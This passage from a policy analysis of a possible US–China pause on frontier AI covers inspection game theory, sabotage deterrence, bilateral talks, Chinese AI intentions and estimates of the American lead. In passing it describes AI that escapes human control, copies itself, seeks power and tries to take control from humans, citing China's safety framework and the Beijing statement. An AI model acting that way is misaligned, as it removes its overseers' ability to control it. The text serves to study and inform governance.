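Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, then. The bigger doubt is whether inspectors would catch secret projects. They can count chips, but they could miss a much better algorithm that makes a small hidden cluster dangerous. *Additional research for Plan A* says that the project's team had "different intuitions" about secret projects and remains very uncertain about them. The estimates of 98.5 per cent and of more than a decade are therefore uncertain too.

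### Would Beijing sign and cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg think Beijing wants a treaty because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would make American companies comply, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They also think inspection is almost impossible, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and design a protein with "no inspectable change in inventory", and because nobody can inspect or cap computing time, model weights or engineering talent.

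This is a strong argument against a treaty that permits some uses of a model and forbids others. It is weaker against a limit on training, because today's frontier models need enormous numbers of chips whatever the models are later used for. Dodge and Hochberg rely on that fact themselves, because they want Washington and its allies to deny China advanced hardware, including chips already "in the wild". A government can't do that without a good idea of where the chips are. Dodge and Hochberg point out that smugglers and cloud services already get around the existing controls, but that is as much a problem for the export controls they recommend as it is for inspectors.

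An agreement cannot depend on Chinese courts or on Beijing's good faith. The United States would have to be able to detect a secret Chinese advance in time to respond, and be willing to start building again if it found one. China would need the same protection against the United States.

### How likely discovery has to be

Gan's paper includes a game that shows how much inspection would be enough. Two countries have agreed to pause, and each can keep the agreement or secretly advance. Each outcome has a value:

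| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

Gan assumed these values, and he says that no evidence guides those for survival and control. He gave survival a value of 1 and control over the future a further 4, which the countries share equally unless one advances while the other pauses. He put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. He then subtracted 0.8 for developing AI or 0.2 for pausing. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

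Suppose that a country considers cheating and expects its rival to discover it in time with probability *p*. If the rival finds out, it resumes development, and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If it doesn't, the cheat gets 3.2. Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 2.5

which gives *p* ≥ 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 per cent. A government can therefore be deterred even if it would probably get away with cheating, because success adds only 0.7 to what it already has, while discovery costs it 1.5.

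With inspection at the minimum level, a government that cheated would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Leaders might try it if they misjudged their interests or valued control more than Gan assumed. More inspection would help, but Gan counts it as a loss to each country, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. By his formula, taking that whole loss at the start of the pause would raise the chance of timely discovery only to about 49 per cent. Reaching 90 per cent would require a loss of about 5.2 for each country. If inspection is that burdensome, it can make cheating unattractive but cannot protect a country from a rival that cheats anyway.

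The threat to resume must also be believable. In Gan's main example it is, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the rival advances is worth only 0.6. But he also tried the much higher risks from his simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let the other side win than race it, so at first nothing deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, racing is survivable enough for the threat to be believable, and cooperation holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. This is a problem for people who think a race would almost certainly be fatal, because a deadlier race increases both sides' need for an agreement but makes it less believable that either would respond to cheating by racing.

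A breakout may also be worth less than 3.2. Gan treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in his simulation a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause still finishes second, even if the leader waits until the end. The follower gains only if it can use its temporary lead, and James Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues gives reasons to doubt that it could do so against a nuclear power. If a successful breakout were worth 2.8, the necessary chance of discovery would fall to 17 per cent.

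Even sufficient inspection does not guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to cheat, both still do best by racing.

### Why the time to respond shrinks

"In time" means before the follower catches up with the frozen leader. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause. The gap in ability between the two countries looks the same throughout, but the time needed to close it shrinks every month because both keep adding chips, even though they have stopped using them to build stronger models. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so the capacity to do research doubles every year. A country that starts cheating after a year can therefore do its own research twice as fast as one that cheats on the first day.

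A shorter time to respond means that inspectors must find things faster, which costs more:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

A race is worth 1.0, so at 24 months both countries would rather race than pay for the inspection. The two options are worth the same at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. Plan A's pause is meant to last five years.

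The date depends heavily on Gan's assumptions:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspection costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspection costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never starts |
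| The two sides are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |

Cheaper inspection helps most. Safety research also helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which lowers the temptation to cheat and raises how much both sides will pay for inspection. Governments could also agree to restart earlier, or tighten the inspections every few months. Gan's game stops applying at month 31.8, because the rest of the 36-month pause is too short for the follower to catch up.

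The last two rows point to a risk in Plan A. Kokotajlo wants other countries to catch up with the frontier so that no company or government has a monopoly on powerful AI. But as the two countries become more alike, each has less time to respond to the other. An agreement signed while America is clearly ahead would also be easier to keep than one signed after China has built as much compute as America.

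Plan A, however, addresses the shrinking window by limiting how much research China could do in secret. Gan's follower secretly runs its whole research programme, whereas a Chinese government under Plan A could hide only about 1.5 per cent of its chips. Speed in Gan's model grows with the square root of compute, so a programme of that size would do its own research at about an eighth of the normal pace. This largely explains why the AI Futures Project expects a secret project to need more than a decade, while Gan's needs a year or less. If China instead seized the chips in the audited data centres, the inspectors would know immediately, and the United States could use its kill switches. Plan A therefore depends above all on inspectors being able to find nearly all the chips.

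### Threatening sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, described a harsher response to a breakout. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project, first with spying and cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, with strikes on its data centres. The three called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argued that it already more or less existed between the great powers and did not require a treaty.

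The same threat could also enforce a treaty. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed ban, Scher (2025) discussed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties. Harsher penalties make up for weaker inspection. In Gan's game, if sabotage reduced the payoff for a discovered cheat from 1.0 to 0, a 22 per cent chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating.

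The name suggests a poor comparison with mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can retaliate after an attack that everybody can see. Sabotage, however, has to come before the rival succeeds, when its intentions may be unclear and its most important progress may be an algorithm that no satellite can photograph. Jason Ross Arnold made a similar criticism in 2025, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. A government might strike too late, or attack a harmless project by mistake. The rival might also recover quickly using copies of its models kept elsewhere.

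A missile strike on a data centre in China or the United States would also be an act of war against a nuclear power. Kill switches agreed in advance are much less dangerous, and inspectors could help confirm whether a breach had happened. Sabotage is therefore more useful as a last resort within an agreement than as a substitute for one.

### Where the talks stand

The two governments are talking, but about much smaller things. In September they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, and the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

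On 10 November Bessent set out plans for the dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He wanted the two sides to exchange views on how to test advanced models before release and keep them under human control, and to have a direct line for serious incidents. He did not say whether the line was working yet, according to VOA.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said he opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The meeting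 was friendly, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Bessent reported the most definite result the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

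None of these measures limits development. An incident channel allows one government to warn the other that a model has escaped or attacked something, but both can keep training stronger models. The military agreement covers who gives the orders, so it would permit an army to use a superintelligence as long as a person approved the attack. The planned exchange on testing comes closest to what a pause would need, because two countries cannot jointly raise a limit on models' abilities until they agree on how to measure those abilities.

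Some supporters of the dialogue want to limit its scope. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, July 2026) recommends exchanging technical practices, advises against anything resembling arms control, and would exclude export controls from the talks. Excluding them might make the talks easier to sustain, but a pause is largely an agreement about chips, so governments that won't discuss chips can't negotiate one.

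Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, instead of waiting for a deal. He expects American rules to slow Chinese laboratories too. The restraint would stay unilateral unless China accepted, so the United States would have to decide in advance how long to keep the offer open.

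## Does Beijing treat AI leadership as a matter of survival?

Whether China would accept an American invitation to slow down depends on what its leaders want from AI. People who expect a refusal often say that China treats leadership in AI as a matter of survival. That phrase combines three claims:

1. China wants to lead the world in AI.
2. Its leaders think that falling behind would endanger the state or the Communist Party.
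3. It is racing to build superintelligence.

Each could be true without the others. Japan once wanted to lead the world in consumer electronics, but its leaders didn't think the country's survival depended on it.

### The ambition to lead

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, under which China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some areas by 2025, and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council wanted a first-mover advantage and connected the competition over AI with national security. It also admitted that China was well behind in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. It set no target for superintelligence and didn't say what would happen to China if it missed the deadlines.

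The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about using AI. It aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents, smart devices and similar products by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, with AI used in factories, laboratories, hospitals and government offices. The policy also covers risks such as opaque models and hallucinations. It sets no deadline for building AI that matches or surpasses people.

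The Party's Central Committee took the same approach in October 2025, in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan. It called for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications and to take extraordinary measures to achieve breakthroughs in several core technologies, including chips.

China does want to lead in AI, but much of its ambition is to lead in using it. A pause would therefore set Beijing back less than the word "leadership" suggests. During a joint halt, Chinese factories and hospitals could still adopt existing AI on schedule. China would miss out on better models, which the State Council also wants, but it would not have to give up its adoption policy.

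### Falling behind as a danger

Xi Jinping came closest to describing technological weakness as a threat to survival in May 2018, a few weeks after Washington had barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese telecoms manufacturer. He told scientists that China could not get core technologies by buying or begging for them, and that it had to control them to guarantee its economic and military security. That October he told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, that AI was an important lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition.

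Chinese officers have been blunter. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a study of Chinese military thinking about AI, the American analyst Elsa Kania quotes Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the military's science and technology commission: "If you don't disrupt, you'll be disrupted!" China's 2019 defence white paper warned of "technology surprise" and a growing technological generation gap, and said the People's Liberation Army was still far behind the world's leading militaries. But Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, who reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for a 2024 report, found many defence experts who doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war.

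All this shows that Chinese leaders regard technological weakness as a threat to national security. None of them wrote in these documents that the Party would fall if America built superintelligence first, the belief that IAPS examined as a premise. Xi has told officials that the Party can't stay in power for long if it can't master the internet, but he was worried about what Chinese people read and write online. A Party with that worry might see an uncontrollable Chinese model as a greater threat than a slightly better American one.

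Lizzi Lee, an analyst quoted in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), describes a narrower fear. She says both countries want to make sure that the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint over them". This fits Xi's 2018 speech. A government that fears dependence, unlike one that thinks second place is fatal, could accept a deal that left it second if it had its own chips and models and nobody could switch them off.

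### Is China racing to build superintelligence?

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AI at or above human level. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said in interviews that his company's goal is AGI. Zhipu and Moonshot have the same goal. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's annual cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only the beginning and that the final aim was superintelligence able to improve itself. Others have been more sceptical. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away.

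A company's aim is not government policy, though, and these companies spend far less than their American competitors. In February 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu later said that it would spend more. Tom's Hardware put the combined capital spending planned by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 at about $725 billion. Alibaba's original plan averages nearly $18 billion a year, about a tenth of the average for those four companies.

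The comparison is rough. Alibaba is one company, ByteDance and Tencent also spend heavily, and some of the American money goes on warehouses and the like. But the Chinese state has not filled the gap. In March 2025 it announced a venture fund for AI, quantum technology and other advanced industries, which it hoped would attract about 1 trillion yuan over 20 years. That is 50 billion yuan a year, less than 3 per cent of the 2025 defence budget. Beijing also supports AI with chip subsidies and cheap electricity. Even so, a government that thought its survival depended on winning the AI race this decade would spend more.

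In July 2025 Xi even complained about too much enthusiasm, asking officials whether every province needed to build industries in AI, computing power and electric cars. A leader who wanted superintelligence above all else would presumably tolerate some waste.

Rendall and colleagues conclude from evidence of this kind that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They point out that the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race are missing, and that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wanted to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". They quote the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks that people associated with the United States have constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues write that some of these people believe the story, while others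 may exaggerate the threat because they want looser rules.

The reservation "in public" matters because a secret programme would look much like no programme from outside. There are some signs of secrecy. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. Rendall and colleagues also rely mainly on other people's summaries of Chinese policy, including a ChinaTalk post from April 2025, five months before Wu's speech. They cite an NBC News story about Chinese talk of superintelligence for comparison but do not discuss it.

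The official documents also contain one notable exception. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to take the development of *tongyong* AI seriously and to guard against its risks. The Chinese term can mean AGI in the American sense, or simply general-purpose AI such as a chatbot, so whether this one sentence suggests a race to AGI or an industrial policy depends on the translation.

#### Unwilling or unable?

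China may be spending less because it cannot get enough advanced chips. If so, its modest spending is weak evidence of its intentions, and it could start racing once it had the chips.

Some Chinese developers' remarks support this. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that a Chinese company had a less than 20 per cent chance of surpassing OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives there blamed limited computing capacity and American export controls. But one analyst suggests in Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026) that they had a reason to sound gloomy, because they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy powerful American chips.

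In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington was still willing to sell. Beijing accepted slower progress to help Chinese chipmakers, whereas a government in a desperate race would have taken every chip it could get and worried about dependence later. This fits Lee's explanation better than a race to superintelligence, but it isn't conclusive, because Beijing may also have been bargaining for better chips.

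Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more optimistic than Lin at the same conference. He argued that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can catch up quickly and sometimes do better, as they did with electric cars (Geopolitechs, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*). This strategy relies on somebody else finding the approach first, so it would make little sense to anyone who believed that the first country to get there would rule the others.

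China's intentions, however, can change faster than anyone can build a data centre. The data centres, engineers and power stations that China is acquiring for AI Plus would also be useful in a race. Rendall and colleagues accept that China might feel compelled to race if the American view of AI as a race takes hold. American negotiators therefore can't assume that China's current policy will last throughout a long pause, but they have some influence over whether it does.

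### How China answered the calls to slow down

The Foreign Ministry gave the official answer on 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). He did not say whether China would slow down if America did.

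Amodei's essay proposed a slowdown but also asked for tighter controls on China, including on its remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). This made the proposal easy for China to refuse. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions for containing China. To Beijing, the proposal looked like a slowdown in which America would keep its lead and try to extend it. China's reaction is therefore weak evidence of how it would answer an offer on equal terms.

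Global Times then quoted experts who developed the charge. Ma Jihua, who works on the telecoms industry, said in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) that a leader who finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. He was too cynical, since OpenAI paused some of its training that month and Anthropic later delayed a training run. Li Yong, who studies international trade, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming edge. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (Global Times, 2026) pointed out that the same companies were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares.

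A state newspaper chose to print these comments, which come from people who mostly study trade and telecoms. They are better evidence of what Beijing wants readers to think about Amodei than of what it thinks about superintelligence.

Five scholars in Shanghai had made a more careful case in June, in Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), after Anthropic said that the world should have the option of a pause. They noted that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before it published its proposal, and launched two new models five days after. They also thought it odd that a company asking for a global pause on safety grounds had reportedly sent engineers to help America's National Security Agency design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that the proposal was meant to make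 China safer as well as America.

Their practical objections would apply to any company's proposal. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres. An agreement between the leading laboratories would not cover thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source developers. Negotiations would take so long that several generations of models might appear before anyone signed. The claim about start-ups is the weakest, because few of them can afford frontier training.

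The Fudan scholars also came closer than the other critics to the survival argument. They wrote that major states treat technological autonomy and fast progress as essential to national security, and that no state is inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. They meant America as well as China. Bessent expected the same of Beijing, so each side's experts cite the other's ambition as a reason not to stop.

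#### "Development is paramount"

Gao Wen gave the clearest refusal on 2 December, at a forum in Hong Kong organised by three Asian universities. Gao, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "simply because of one concern or another", as Faisal reports. He does not speak for the government, but he was rejecting restrictions on development in general, so his objection would also apply to a joint slowdown.

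Gao allowed one exception, according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. Governments could restrict systems that might exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. This overlaps a little with Amodei's wish to limit AI that builds better AI, but it might not cover a system that does a great deal of research on its successor without changing its own goals.

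Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University who chaired the discussion, raised a problem with rules like Gao's. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set. If he is right, a government that waits for a model to exceed its design before restricting it may act too late.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, preferred to let evidence and market forces set the pace. He compared AI with civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. That is a demanding standard, since regulators must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can sell tickets for it. Gong also wanted mandatory incident reporting, and suggested that China and the United States agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each must report.

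None of these critics argued that a slowdown would bring down the Chinese state. They said that the proposal was self-interested or unenforceable, or that China still had a lot of developing to do. An American negotiator could address each of these public objections, for example by dropping the new chip restrictions or proposing inspections. However, a government might keep a deeper fear to itself.

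### Chinese warnings about loss of control

Chinese officials also talk about losing control of AI. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance failed to keep up (The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*, 2026). The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, has called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks (Business Standard). In September 2025 Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, told the UN Security Council that AI must remain under human control (CoinGeek's *China pushes global action on AI, lethal autonomous weapons*).

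"Control" can mean several things in these speeches. Ma was talking partly about autonomous weapons, and a security minister may be thinking of leaks, fraud or political speech. The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document from September 2024, is much more explicit. In it, a national standards committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans, which is nearly the scenario that worries people in San Francisco.

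Some of the country's most eminent scientists share the worry. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao joined Western researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in signing a statement in Beijing that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese scientists' concern about the most advanced AI began with a small group in the late 2010s and has since reached people with access to the government. Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister, have prominent roles in the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

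Their influence has limits. The association's name includes the word "development", and Xue chaired the panel at which Gao said that development came first. Official fear of losing control has so far led to speeches, standards and rules about release. Beijing requires companies to register many public chatbots and assess their security before launch, but it has not capped the training of frontier models.

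### How a fear for survival could help or hurt

Suppose Chinese leaders do care about AI mainly because they want to stay in power. They would have a reason to race, because America could build superintelligence first and use it against them. But they would also have a reason to stop, because somebody's AI could escape control and bring down every government, including theirs.

An invented example shows how the two interact. Suppose that if both countries race, there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody loses control of AI, and otherwise each country is equally likely to win. If only China stops, the chance of losing control falls to 12 per cent, but otherwise America wins. If both stop, the chance is 2 per cent and nobody wins. The table shows how likely the Party is to stay in power, depending on how dangerous its leaders think an American victory would be.

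| Chance that an American victory topples the Party | Both race | China stops alone | Both stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 78% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 60% | 44% | 98% |
| 100% | 40% | 0% | 98% |

Chinese leaders who have little fear of an American victory do better by stopping, even alone. Once they put the danger above about 17 per cent, they do better by racing than by stopping alone. Fear for survival therefore makes China less willing to stop alone, as people who call AI leadership a matter of survival expect, but it also makes an agreement to stop together more valuable. Compared with racing, stopping together improves the Party's chances by 20 percentage points in the top row and by 58 in the bottom row.

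In the middle row, suppose that a race carries a 60 per cent chance of losing control instead of 20, and that the chance falls to 36 per cent if China stops alone. The Party then survives 30 per cent of the time if both sides race and 32 per cent if only China stops. Leaders would have to be extremely worried about the technology before they stopped alone, but a reliable agreement would appeal to them at a much lower level of worry.

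The word "reliable" matters in that sentence because the last column assumes that America keeps its word and doesn't win after the pause ends. China can tolerate a lag of some months while neither country's models can overthrow a government. But if Washington kept tightening its chip controls during the pause, China would be further behind when development resumed, and the pause would only have postponed its defeat. A Chinese government that feared for its survival would therefore probably ask for an end to the controls, or a guarantee about the restart, before signing.

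Leaders may also fear falling behind a rival more than losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Governments have centuries of experience with foreign enemies but none with superintelligence, which policymakers may dismiss as science fiction. That would be inconsistent if they also feared an American superintelligence, because a system powerful enough to topple the Party for Washington could also do it by accident. But people are often inconsistent in this way, and Americans who talk only about winning encourage it.

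The Party has curbed Chinese companies before when it thought they were slipping out of its control. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Jack Ma's payments company, two days before it was due to raise about $37 billion. A long campaign against other technology companies followed and greatly reduced their value. No American rival stood to gain much from Ant's troubles, so this was an easier decision than halting frontier AI would be. But the crackdown shows that Chinese leaders will give up growth in a prized industry when they believe their authority is at risk.

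Convincing them that AI is such a risk may take evidence they trust. An American company's warning is unlikely to be enough, for the reasons the Fudan scholars gave. Rendall and colleagues suggest bringing more Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety, and sharing methods for keeping AI under control even without an agreement to slow down. During the Cold War, Washington similarly gave Moscow information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so in its own interest, since a Soviet warhead fired by a rogue officer could have hit the United States.

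## How far Chinese laboratories depend on American progress

Even if the Chinese government were determined to race, it could go only as fast as its laboratories. If they would progress very slowly without American work to follow, Beijing's intentions would matter less and America could safely stop for longer. Researchers know the size of the American lead fairly well. They are much less sure how large it would be if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American ones, and the case for slowing down alone depends on the answer.

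### The size of the lead

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day since 2023, its researchers took the best Chinese model and calculated how long it had been since an American model first surpassed it, treating scores within one point as equal. In data up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which was by then 14 months old. No Chinese model in the data had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

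The individual scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, scored 144.6, with a margin of error from about 141 to 147. An OpenAI model from January 2025 scored 141 and o3 scored nearly 147, so this error alone could change the estimated Chinese lag by two or three months, but it is far too small for China to have been ahead. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would probably match American models that year, which was therefore wrong, at least on this index.

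Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, while the leading American models are closed. The lag of open models behind closed ones is therefore a reasonable proxy for China's lag behind America. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed by four months on average since January. An earlier estimate was three months.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). It gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated computer networks. One network requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months earlier. On the networks, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Through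 most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

The American government's testers put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The lead looks small in Stanford University's AI Index, which uses results from Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent, down from 17 per cent in 2023, the defence magazine War on the Rocks reports.

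### Why the measurements disagree

The percentage gap in Arena ratings means very little. Arena's ratings work like chess ratings, in which only the difference between two players matters. With top ratings of around 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the higher-rated model should win about 56 of every 100 comparisons. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would fall to 1.6 per cent even though no model had changed. Many voters also ask everyday questions, which a model several months out of date may answer just as well.

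Other percentages are almost as unreliable. SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared three measures of the gap and got results from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent. It also found that developers' self-reported scores were about five percentage points higher than independent ones, although Chinese companies did not exaggerate significantly more than American ones.

Figures in months are easier to interpret, but they depend on release dates. American laboratories often keep finished models to themselves for months, which is why ChinaTalk adds two months to Epoch AI's average. A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leader has improved in that time. Two American models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2 only matched models from before those jumps, and the institute warned that this result did not predict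 whether open models would make similar jumps.

The measured gap between Chinese and American models also depends on the kind of test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped Arena's coding ranking within hours of its launch in July 2026, the first Chinese model to do so, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. British and American government testers then jointly tested it on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

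Most of the evidence fits an American lead of six to nine months. In July, one technology executive told NDTV that "soon there won't be a gap at all", but by November Tom's Hardware was reporting that the gap might grow to nine months. Epoch AI had put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and newer American models had come out since. Part of the 18-point gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index comes from a change in the index's tests, which pushed Chinese models down a little, rather than from real progress.

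### From chips to months

To measure how much Chinese laboratories gain by following American ones, researchers need to know how far behind the Chinese laboratories would otherwise be. The Institute for Progress (IFP) started from the sixteenfold American advantage in compute, which already accounts for the chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

Estimates of the ratio of American to Chinese computing power vary widely because they count different things. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI compute at 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent, or about five to one. 80,000 Hours says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. IFP's ratio is the most relevant here, since individual companies train frontier models and China can use chips it did not make.

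The next step is to convert the gap in chips into a gap in time. The leaders' compute grows every year, so a laboratory with a sixteenth of it today has roughly what the leaders had some time ago. IFP based its figure of about 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling of compute, on how ability has risen with compute in the past.

IFP then estimated that distillation makes up about 6.5 of the 13 months, based on DeepSeek's distillation experiments and other evidence that ChinaTalk calls "useful (albeit scarce)". Two doublings are worth 6.5 months, so distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He seems to have started from a smaller gap,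 since the article puts Chinese models three to six months behind.

IFP's two estimates leave a lead of 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch AI measured. The match is only weak evidence for the estimates, because the calculation is sensitive to both the compute ratio and the true size of the lead. The table keeps IFP's 3.25 months per doubling and changes the other numbers.

| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone | Left to explain if the real lead is 7 months | Left to explain if it is 9 months |
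|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 months | 0.5 months | Nothing |
| 8 times | 9.8 months | 2.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 16 times | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 32 times | 16.3 months | 9.3 months | 7.3 months |

The last two columns have to cover distillation, all other drafting, and anything that Chinese laboratories do better on their own. If the lead is nine months, as ChinaTalk believes, a sixteenfold advantage leaves only four months for all of these together. IFP attributes more than four months to distillation alone. Distillation may therefore be worth less than IFP thinks, or Chinese laboratories may be losing ground in some other way that cancels part of the benefit.

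The rate of 3.25 months per doubling is also rough. In Epoch AI's speculative estimates, xAI used more than seven times as much compute to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored higher. How a company uses its chips can evidently matter as much as several doublings of compute. IFP's 6.5 months is the best estimate available, but the true figure could easily be three months or nine.

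### How a laboratory distils a rival's model

A Chinese company that wants to distil an American model would typically do the following:

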